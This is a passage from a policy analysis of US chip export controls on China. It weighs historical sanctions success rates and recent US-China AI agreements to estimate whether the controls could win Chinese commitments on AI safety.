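The restrictions on software and ethane were coercive sanctions, because the United States imposed them as leverage and lifted them when China agreed to supply rare earths. The restriction on the H20 chip doesn't fit neatly as either a coercive sanction or a denial control, because Washington imposed it on security grounds and then lifted it as part of a bargain.

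Trump went further in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell its much more powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to allow this in January 2026. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has publicly offered to ease the chip controls in return for Chinese action on AI risk.

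China has bought few of these chips. In an interview on 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He described "a paucity of orders" for it, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Slow licensing may also have discouraged buyers. In a CSIS survey of semiconductor and information technology companies published in March 2026, 56 percent reported average licence reviews of more than 180 days, though the survey was not specific to the H200.

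On 16 November, four days before Bessent's interview, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new rule also covers chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In his account of the rule, Bessent did not suggest that China could get it reversed by changing a policy. The main chip rules therefore remain a denial control, although the United States has sometimes traded parts of them for other things.

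### How the datasets would classify the controls

HSEO ends in 2000 and TIES in 2005, so neither includes the chip controls, but their rules indicate how their compilers would have treated the controls. The official justification of October 2022 would place them among the purely military restrictions that Hufbauer and colleagues mostly leave out. But CSIS reports that the Biden administration saw export controls as a way to slow China's development of advanced AI, which has civilian as well as military uses. That resembles the Cold War embargoes, so Hufbauer and colleagues would probably have included the chip controls under military impairment.

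The Cold War embargoes are discouraging precedents, since Hufbauer and colleagues scored those on both the Soviet bloc and China as failures. But scoring sanctions by how much they contributed to the outcome can understate the effect of controls meant to deny technology. If Soviet engineers spent years copying machines they could otherwise have bought, the embargo achieved some of its purpose, even if other causes mattered far more to the final result.

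Talks on AI would barely affect the HSEO score of the chip controls, because the score depends mainly on the sender's most ambitious goal, which here is weakening China's military.

The TIES definition of a sanction seems to exclude controls whose purpose is denial. Yet the dataset's list of issues includes a code for denying strategic materials, so it was clearly meant to cover some such controls. The October 2022 statement would probably meet the dataset's loose requirement for a demand, because it described China's military use of chips. The controls would probably count as a case that began when the United States imposed them and has no outcome yet. It is hard to say what a concession would look like, since China would have to give up using advanced chips for military purposes and convince Washington that it had.

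The rare earth disputes would probably enter TIES separately because they involved different complaints. In the spring of 2025 China restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs and controls, and the United States responded by restricting exports of software and ethane. A coder could record one case with each country as the sender and code the June deal as a negotiated settlement in both. Under TIES's looser definition of success, that one truce would count as a success for each side. Hufbauer and colleagues might exclude both cases as commercial bargaining.

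The chip rule could qualify as a sanction in the GSDB, which covers 2022, even without a demand, and its later expansions might count as separate cases. Because officials mentioned human rights abuses, a compiler could list human rights as one of the rule's objectives and would then have to decide whether China had complied.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them at a meeting in California. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

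In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision and provides no way to check compliance, but both governments published it.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The two summits produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks, set up trade and investment bodies, and extend the trade war truce until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The May summit led to a Board of Trade, while the specific commitments on AI date from September.

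Shortly before the Washington summit, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a discussion on AI at a round of trade talks in New York. It was the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), though they had already held talks on AI in Geneva. The New York round also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, according to CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

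On 26 September, after Xi's state visit, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

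The White House also said that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement of the same deal by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The wording hardly matters, but the difference is a reason to look for Chinese confirmation before treating an American account of a summit as a Chinese commitment.

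The governments also disagree about what the dialogue is for. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said it must not "drift toward global governance". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), welcomed further exchanges with the United States but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

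ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he next wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He said the Shenzhen summit later that month would advance the dialogue. A commentary published on 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as set for November and argued that the two governments should now discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place by the end of the month.

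The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced a further understanding, but the American and Chinese accounts of it differ. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or record an agreement on this point.

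*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent's version is much broader than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional weapons, but the evidence that China accepted it is weaker. Even on his account, "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or that a general approves an operation that AI systems then carry out.

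### Evidence for and against a link to chips

The strongest evidence that the controls helped bring about these agreements is that the two sides negotiated them alongside trade issues. In Geneva, diplomats and security officials had met to discuss only AI. In 2026, Bessent and He discussed AI along with tariffs and the trade truce, which meant either side could have traded a concession on one subject for one on another. Bessent's department also helped draft the November chip rule, so he was involved in both the pressure and the talks.

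China also had a reason to please Washington. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump is Xi's best option for stopping it. If she is right, agreeing to an AI channel would help keep Trump friendly while committing China to little. But she is explaining Xi's warmth towards Trump in general and does not mention a bargain over AI.

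The timing of the agreements is less helpful, because China agreed to steps on AI both after the United States widened the controls and after it relaxed them.

| Step on AI | What had happened to the chip controls beforehand |
|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | The US widened them in October 2023 |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | The US had kept them in force and was preparing to widen them |
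| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The US had allowed licensed H200 sales since the start of the year |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | The US had tightened them three days earlier |

The Shenzhen understanding does not look like a concession Beijing made in return for relief from US restrictions, since it came just after the United States had imposed new ones. A threat of still more controls could explain it, but the Chinese commerce ministry publicly responded to the November rule by threatening countermeasures.

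China also seems to have wanted talks, which further weakens the link. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, along with more than two dozen other countries, most of which had no advanced chips to withhold. A government that agrees to something it already favours has not made a concession, even if another government is restricting its trade.

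The incident channel is the most likely exception, because Stan reports that the United States proposed it. The request was specific, and China agreed to it within about a week. But there is no sign that China resisted or that Bessent offered or threatened anything to get it. In his November interview he listed the military understanding among the trip's main achievements and said it had "nothing to do with competition". Officials usually like to take credit when economic pressure works, so his remark is modest evidence that the controls played no direct part.

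The usual comparison with similar disputes that didn't involve sanctions isn't available either. The United States introduced the chip controls seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, and governments began holding summits on AI risk only after that. The two countries had not discussed AI risk before the controls, so nobody can compare China's conduct before and after them.

### Scoring the agreements

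Hufbauer and colleagues' formula multiplies a score for the policy result by a score for the sanctions' contribution, and counts a product of 9 or more as a success. Applying it here means assuming that the United States wanted talks and used the controls to get them. The result of the September agreement could then score 4 if the aim was only to set up a dialogue and a channel. If the aim was a working system, 3 seems fairer, because the channel has no published definition of an incident. The result of the Shenzhen understanding scores 2, meaning unclear but possibly positive, until China confirms the part about military decisions.

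| Agreement and result score | Controls made agreement harder (1) | Contributed little or nothing (2) | Contributed substantially (3) | Were decisive (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, fully achieved (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| September, partly achieved (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Shenzhen, unclear (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The September agreement counts as a success if the controls contributed substantially and a failure if they contributed little, whichever result score is used. The Shenzhen understanding can't reach 9, the threshold for success, even if the controls were decisive. If Beijing confirmed Bessent's account, the understanding's result score would rise to 3 and its scores would match the middle row.

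A contribution score of 2 fits the evidence best. The controls may have made China more eager to stay on good terms with Trump, but no official on either side has connected them to the AI talks, and China had its own reasons to hold the talks. A score of 3 would be defensible if evidence showed that Chinese leaders accepted the AI channel to head off new restrictions. A score of 1 is also possible, since China used the Geneva talks to complain about the controls, and the dispute may have delayed a second round.

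TIES allows the same events to be coded in several ways. The most faithful coding would record no episode about AI talks, because the United States made no threat or demand that it linked to the controls. The October 2022 rule would remain a separate case without an outcome.

A coder who treated the controls as pressure for talks would probably record a negotiated settlement after imposition, since both governments promised to alert each other to incidents. That is a success under the looser TIES definition but not under the strict one. Partial acquiescence by China would fit only if China had resisted the alert channel and then given way. If the coder compared settlement scores instead, a reciprocal agreement might well give the two sides equal scores, which is not a success for the sender.

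The GSDB records the stated objectives of sanctions, and AI talks are not among those of the chip rules. If a compiler added them anyway, the announcements of 26 September would be enough to rate that objective a total success or a settlement, because the GSDB's ratings do not depend on what caused the outcome.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are likely to discuss the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. If the US agreed there to ease chip controls in return for a defined Chinese commitment on AI, researchers who code sanctions cases could for the first time connect a demand, an offer and a concession.

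## What the historical rates imply for chip controls and AI negotiations

A forecaster can start with the base rate, which is how often something happened in a group of similar cases, called the reference class. Suppose a builder promises to finish a kitchen in a very old house in six weeks. The builder finished eight of 40 earlier kitchens in modern houses that quickly, but all five in old houses took longer. The base rate is 20 percent for modern houses, zero for old ones and 18 percent for all 45 kitchens.

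The old houses are the closest match, but five late kitchens could be bad luck. A forecaster can combine the two groups by counting the 20 percent rate for modern houses as, say, ten cases with two successes. Adding the five old houses gives 2 in 15, or 13 percent. Someone who thought the age of the house mattered less might count the modern rate as twenty cases and get 4 in 25, or 16 percent.

### The argument from the historical rate

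Applied to the chip controls, the simplest forecast rests on three premises:

1. The controls belong with past coercive sanctions.
2. Those sanctions succeeded at a known rate.
3. Nothing makes this case more or less likely to succeed than the average one.

If all three are true, the chance that the controls win a Chinese concession on AI is the historical rate, which would be about one in three by Hufbauer and colleagues' count.

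The chip controls are a poor match for coercive sanctions, because Washington adopted them to deny China a capability and attached no demand about AI. But officials have used some of them for bargaining. *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the controls on chipmaking equipment "foundational", because Washington uses them to hold back Chinese chip production, and the short-lived restrictions on chip-design software "transactional".

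The restriction on the H20 chip is harder to classify. The Commerce Department imposed it in April 2025, and when the administration reversed it in July, officials said for the first time that they had meant it as a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the reversal was a concession in return for rare earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. A researcher who accepted the later explanation would count the restriction as a successful coercive sanction, even though the demand became public only after China had met it. If governments call a control coercive mainly when it has worked, the record will overstate how often coercive sanctions succeed.

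The second premise fails because there is no single known rate. Each of these answers a different question:

| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4% (Pape) | The target made a significant concession, and no other explanation is more credible than sanctions |
| 27% (TIES, strict) | The target gave way, wholly or partly |
| 34% (HSEO) | The sender got at least part of what it wanted, and sanctions contributed substantially |
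| 41% (TIES, looser) | The target gave way, or the two sides settled |
| 54% (HSEO) | The sender got at least part of what it wanted, for whatever reason |

The 54 percent rate is the most relevant of these to whether China will do what Washington wants on AI, and the 34 percent rate is more relevant to whether the controls will help bring that about. Neither rate has a comparison group, so neither measures how much difference sanctions make.

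The third premise is false because China differs from the average target in ways associated with failure in past sanctions, and the likely demands on AI range from very small to very large.

### Modest and major demands on AI

Asking China to attend talks, or to join an incident channel that covers only accidents at companies, would be a modest demand because neither would threaten its government or its military strength. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Requiring China to report failures in military systems would be closer to a major demand, because it would reveal weaknesses to its main rival.

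Verified limits on AI development would be a major demand. They would restrict a technology that both governments consider vital to their armies and economies, and foreign inspectors would have to learn what Chinese developers were training and how much computing power they were using. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposes checking leading AI companies by having outside evaluators work inside each one with access like that of employees. Beijing might find such evaluators harder to accept than the limits themselves.

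The terms of a limit on AI matter as much as its strictness. Simon Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. Dodge and Hochberg argue almost the reverse in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and a limit would slow the leader more.

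Both could be right about different agreements. A common ceiling on capability would stop American developers first and let Chinese developers catch up, while an equal cut in the pace of progress would preserve the American lead. Chip controls widen that lead, which makes the second kind of agreement worse for China. Pressure meant to win a limit can therefore also make one harder for China to accept.

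### Adjusting the headline rates

The table takes the 34 percent rate as a starting point and gives the direction in which each feature of the dispute moves it.

| Feature of the dispute | Direction | Evidence from the record |
|---|---|---|
| China is a rival | Down | 19% success against hostile targets |
| China is very large | Down | No success in 11 observations on China and the Soviet Union or Russia, though size alone made little difference elsewhere |
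| The US has already imposed the controls | Slightly down | Targets that give in to imposed sanctions usually do so within months, and the controls are four years old |
| The US has made no explicit demand on AI | Sharply down | China can't tell what would end the controls |
| Allies support the controls in part | Unclear | Since 1970 the US has succeeded in 44% of cases with partners and 20% alone |
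| China is building substitutes | Down, probably more each year | Sanctions work better when they cost the target more |

The missing demand is the hardest feature to quantify. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, advise governments to choose a limited goal and state it publicly from the beginning. This is advice rather than a measurement, and the datasets can't be used to measure the effect because researchers score success against some demand or goal.

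The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group that opposes the controls, reported in May 2026 that China's imports of chipmaking equipment had reached a record $51.1 billion. The American share of those imports fell from 23 to 9 percent over ten years, and most of the growth came from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. Dutch and Japanese firms have therefore replaced some of what American firms no longer sell, despite the Dutch government's own controls. Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic equipment market also rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. Since December 2025, Chinese chip factories that want approval to expand have had to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic firms.

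The effects of China's size and its rivalry with the United States are easier to quantify. The 11 failures against China and the Soviet Union or Russia are closely comparable, but there are few of them. Counting the general success rate of 34 percent as ten cases and adding the 11 failures gives 3.4 successes in 21 cases, or 16 percent. Starting from the 19 percent rate for hostile targets gives 9 percent. That figure counts most of the 11 failures twice, because they are already among the hostile cases, but removing them from the hostile cases first would raise it only to about 12 percent.

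Hufbauer and colleagues also found that modest demands on hostile targets succeeded 13 percent of the time. Only 2 of their 48 observations on hostile targets, or 4 percent, succeeded without military force or the threat of it, and nobody is threatening force over AI. Together these figures suggest that a stated American demand on China that rests on sanctions already in force has about a 5 to 15 percent chance of success. The figures come from overlapping cases, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The range could also be too low, because several of the 11 failures were never serious attempts to win a concession.

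### Why multiplying the adjustments goes wrong

It is tempting to give each feature a ratio and multiply. If sanctions succeed half as often against rivals and half as often against large states, a large rival would seem to yield a quarter as often as the average target. That is correct only if each feature has the same proportional effect whether or not the other is present. Suppose 100 sanctions had these results:

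| Target | Cases | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both large and a rival | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Rival only | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Large only | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Neither | 75 | 35 | 47% |
| All | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Sanctions succeeded against 4 of the 20 rivals and 4 of the 20 large states. That is 20 percent of each group, half the overall rate of 40 percent. The rate for large rivals is also 20 percent. Halving the overall rate once for rivalry and again for size would give 10 percent, which is too low because most of the rivals are also large states, so the calculation counts one disadvantage twice.

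Multiplying can also make the estimate too high. In the HSEO data, sanctions with modest goals succeeded 1.5 times as often as the average (51 against 34 percent), and sanctions on hostile targets succeeded 0.56 times as often (19 against 34 percent). Multiplying 34 percent by both ratios predicts that modest demands on hostile targets succeed 28 percent of the time, but the actual rate is 13 percent. A modest demand seems to help much less when the target expects further conflict with the sender. The 13 percent is also uncertain, since it covers only some of the 43 modest observations, but it comes directly from cases of modest demands on hostile targets.

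The same problem affects the other features of the chip dispute. China is building substitutes partly because it is large enough to afford them and partly because it regards the United States as a rival. Measures against rivals also typically come without a demand, since a government that mainly wants to weaken an opponent has little reason to say what would satisfy it. Applying a separate discount for each feature would lower the estimate several times for much the same reason.

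### Ranges for three outcomes

The ranges below cover the period to the end of 2027. The middle column is the chance that the outcome occurs for any reason. The last column is the chance that it occurs and that the current controls contributed substantially, which is the standard Hufbauer and colleagues use. The ranges are judgements that start from the rates above, not the results of a formula.

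| Outcome by the end of 2027 | Occurs for any reason | Occurs, with a substantial contribution from today's controls |
|---|---|---|
| Another round of official AI talks | 85–95% | 3–10% |
| A limited undertaking that both sides confirm, such as an incident channel with named contacts and an agreed definition | 50–70% | 2–8% |
| Verified limits on AI development | Under 2% | Well under 1% |

China's conduct is a far better guide to whether it will attend talks than the history of sanctions. Its officials have already attended two rounds and agreed to a continuing dialogue. The main risk is a wider breakdown in relations, for example if the trade truce lapses in January. Because China will probably attend anyway, the controls can raise the chance that it does by 15 percentage points at most. The last column isn't zero because Chinese leaders may still value the talks partly as a way to discourage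 new controls.

Beijing has also accepted the incident channel, but it is unclear whether the two governments will make it work. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Both governments evidently find it easy to promise communication, but the AI channel still has no published terms. The estimate for the controls' contribution, 2 to 8 percent, is lower than the 5 to 15 percent for a stated demand because Washington has made no demand and China is finding substitutes.

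Verified limits on AI would require China to accept inspection, the United States to accept limits on itself, and both to agree on what to measure. Trump rejected global regulation of AI as recently as November. If the two countries did reach an agreement, though, the chip controls would very probably be part of the negotiations, so they would deserve some credit in a large share of those cases.

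### Offers to ease controls and threats to tighten them

An offer to ease the controls in exchange for a Chinese commitment on AI would be a different case, because Beijing would know what Washington wanted and what it would get in return. A threat to tighten them unless China agreed would be different too. Goldstein and Salib recommend the threat, arguing that the United States should be ready to throttle China's access to AI technology to reach a deal that slows both countries.

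What Washington can offer or threaten depends on how much its policy can change China's access to computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates that access under two policies. Under the transactional policy, Chinese firms could rent American computing power through large US cloud companies. Under the strict policy, Washington would enforce its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms.

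| Year and Chinese chip production | Transactional policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, if Chinese production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

The choice of policy changes the 2030 gap by a factor of more than three if China's chip industry grows slowly, but less than two if it grows quickly. Slow growth would therefore give Washington a great deal to trade, and Beijing has a reason to wait if its leaders expect fast growth. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they explain why both governments care so much about how fast China can replace American chips.

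Washington would also have to offer something China wants. Chinese firms have placed few orders for the H200, so letting them buy more would probably win little. Beijing would value access to chipmaking equipment or newer chips more, but granting it would be a bigger concession for Washington.

Threats have a different weakness, since they work only if the target can avoid the penalty by complying. Washington tightened its controls just before the Shenzhen summit without asking for anything on AI, and it had reversed the H20 ban within months of imposing it. If controls tighten and loosen for reasons unrelated to China's conduct on AI, Chinese leaders have little reason to believe that a concession would prevent new controls or that a promised relaxation would last.

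The United States and China have bargained with export controls before, in the rare earth deal of June 2025. The starting point for estimating whether a threat will work is the TIES success rate, about 11 percent in disputes over security and 23 percent in disputes over other issues. Those rates exclude negotiated settlements, and threats seem to work better when paired with a reward.

An explicit exchange over a limited commitment might therefore have a 15 to 35 percent chance of producing an agreement to which the chip offer or threat contributed substantially. For verified limits, 1 to 5 percent seems reasonable. The chance for a limited commitment is well above the 2 to 8 percent for the existing controls, mostly because China would have a specific demand to respond to. But making a chip concession in return for a modest commitment could waste a bargaining tool, since China has made several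 such commitments without getting a concession.

### The debate over chips as leverage

Two groups believe that chips give Washington power over Beijing. One would withhold chips to protect the American lead in computing power, while the other would sell them so that China comes to depend on American technology.

Anthropic has been among the most prominent advocates of withholding advanced chips from China. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at the company, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor the United States could control, and that such access could let China's Communist Party close the gap. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks to their innovation and US export controls, and should not squander it. This evidence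 concerns whether controls preserve the lead and doesn't bear directly on whether China would trade anything to narrow it.

Amodei (2026) doesn't present the controls as something to trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he summarises his plan as seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the incident channel in a footnote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also says the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He backs three bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that exported chips stay in authorised locations.

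On this view, the lead gives American companies time to slow down safely, whether or not China agrees to do the same. Rhodium Group explains the reasoning. If AI systems that can build their own successors are as dangerous as Anthropic believes, the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too, and controls could slow China without its agreement. Amodei had made a related point in an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the *ChinaTalk* podcast. He said his worry about an AI race and his support for controls "aren't really opposed", since he was worried about a race between two equally matched countries.

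Lutnick and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued for keeping China dependent on American technology. Lutnick said that selling the H20 would get Chinese developers "addicted" to that technology and deprive the Chinese chipmaker Huawei of customers. The best evidence for this view in 2025 was that Nvidia's software was much easier to use than Huawei's, and Rhodium Group expected the H20 to sell easily in the short run. But it doubted the dependence would last, because Beijing's security policy is to avoid relying on its chief rival. The shortage of H200 orders in 2026 supports that doubt, although slow American licensing may explain part of the shortage.

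Critics of the controls say they sour relations. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after Amodei published his September essay, which urged Washington not to sell advanced chips to China, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while advocating restrictions to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese AI models, so it has a commercial interest in restricting them. Nvidia has an equally clear commercial interest in selling chips to China.

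These statements show real resentment, but China's conduct is better evidence. Less than two weeks after the commerce ministry's rebuke, Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The controls haven't prevented agreements that require only small concessions. They could still hinder agreements that require larger concessions and more trust, but nobody has tested that.

Critics also argue that controls speed up China's switch to domestic technology. The Internet Governance Project cites its equipment figures as evidence, and *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration*, published by Just Security in December 2025, says Xi responded to the controls by pushing harder for domestic innovation. Yet the same article cites an estimate by the historian Chris Miller that China has spent the equivalent of the whole US CHIPS Act, about $53 billion, on its chip industry virtually every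 year since 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. The controls probably made Chinese firms more willing to buy domestic equipment, but Beijing had already chosen self-reliance.

Easing the controls might not slow substitution either. If Washington allows more advanced chips whenever Huawei catches up, as the Trump administration's reasoning in 2025 implied, then every Chinese advance also gives China access to better American chips. Rhodium Group made this point in July 2025, adding that Chinese developers would keep hedging against a future crackdown. Substitution therefore weakens American leverage under either policy, and the disagreement is over which policy does so faster.

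Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions the value of the lead itself. It argues that smuggling undermines the controls and that more efficient algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. It concedes that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. If so, relief still has some value to Beijing, though smuggling and better algorithms reduce what the US can get in return.

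A last group would not trade the controls for any Chinese concession. Just Security argues that some technologies are too important to national security to serve as "just another trade variable", and that Beijing learned from Trump's meeting with Xi in Busan in late 2025 that the controls were negotiable. The sale of H200 chips soon afterwards supports the claim that they were negotiable, but it isn't evidence that trading them is always unwise, since that depends on what Washington gets in return. Just Security itself says that Trump's instinct to use chip access as leverage isn't wrong, but objects to how he has done it.

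Dodge and Hochberg think no Chinese promise on AI could be worth having. They argue that American courts would enforce an agreement at home while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored it. They add that inspectors can't tell a harmless AI model from a dangerous one, because the same system can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. Their evidence on cheating is mainly China's record on trade agreements and analogies with Germany after 1919 and the Soviet Union. Their point about inspection is stronger, but it applies mostly to limits on what models can do. A limit on the size of data centres would be easier to check, and an incident channel needs no inspectors, although a government could still keep its accidents secret.
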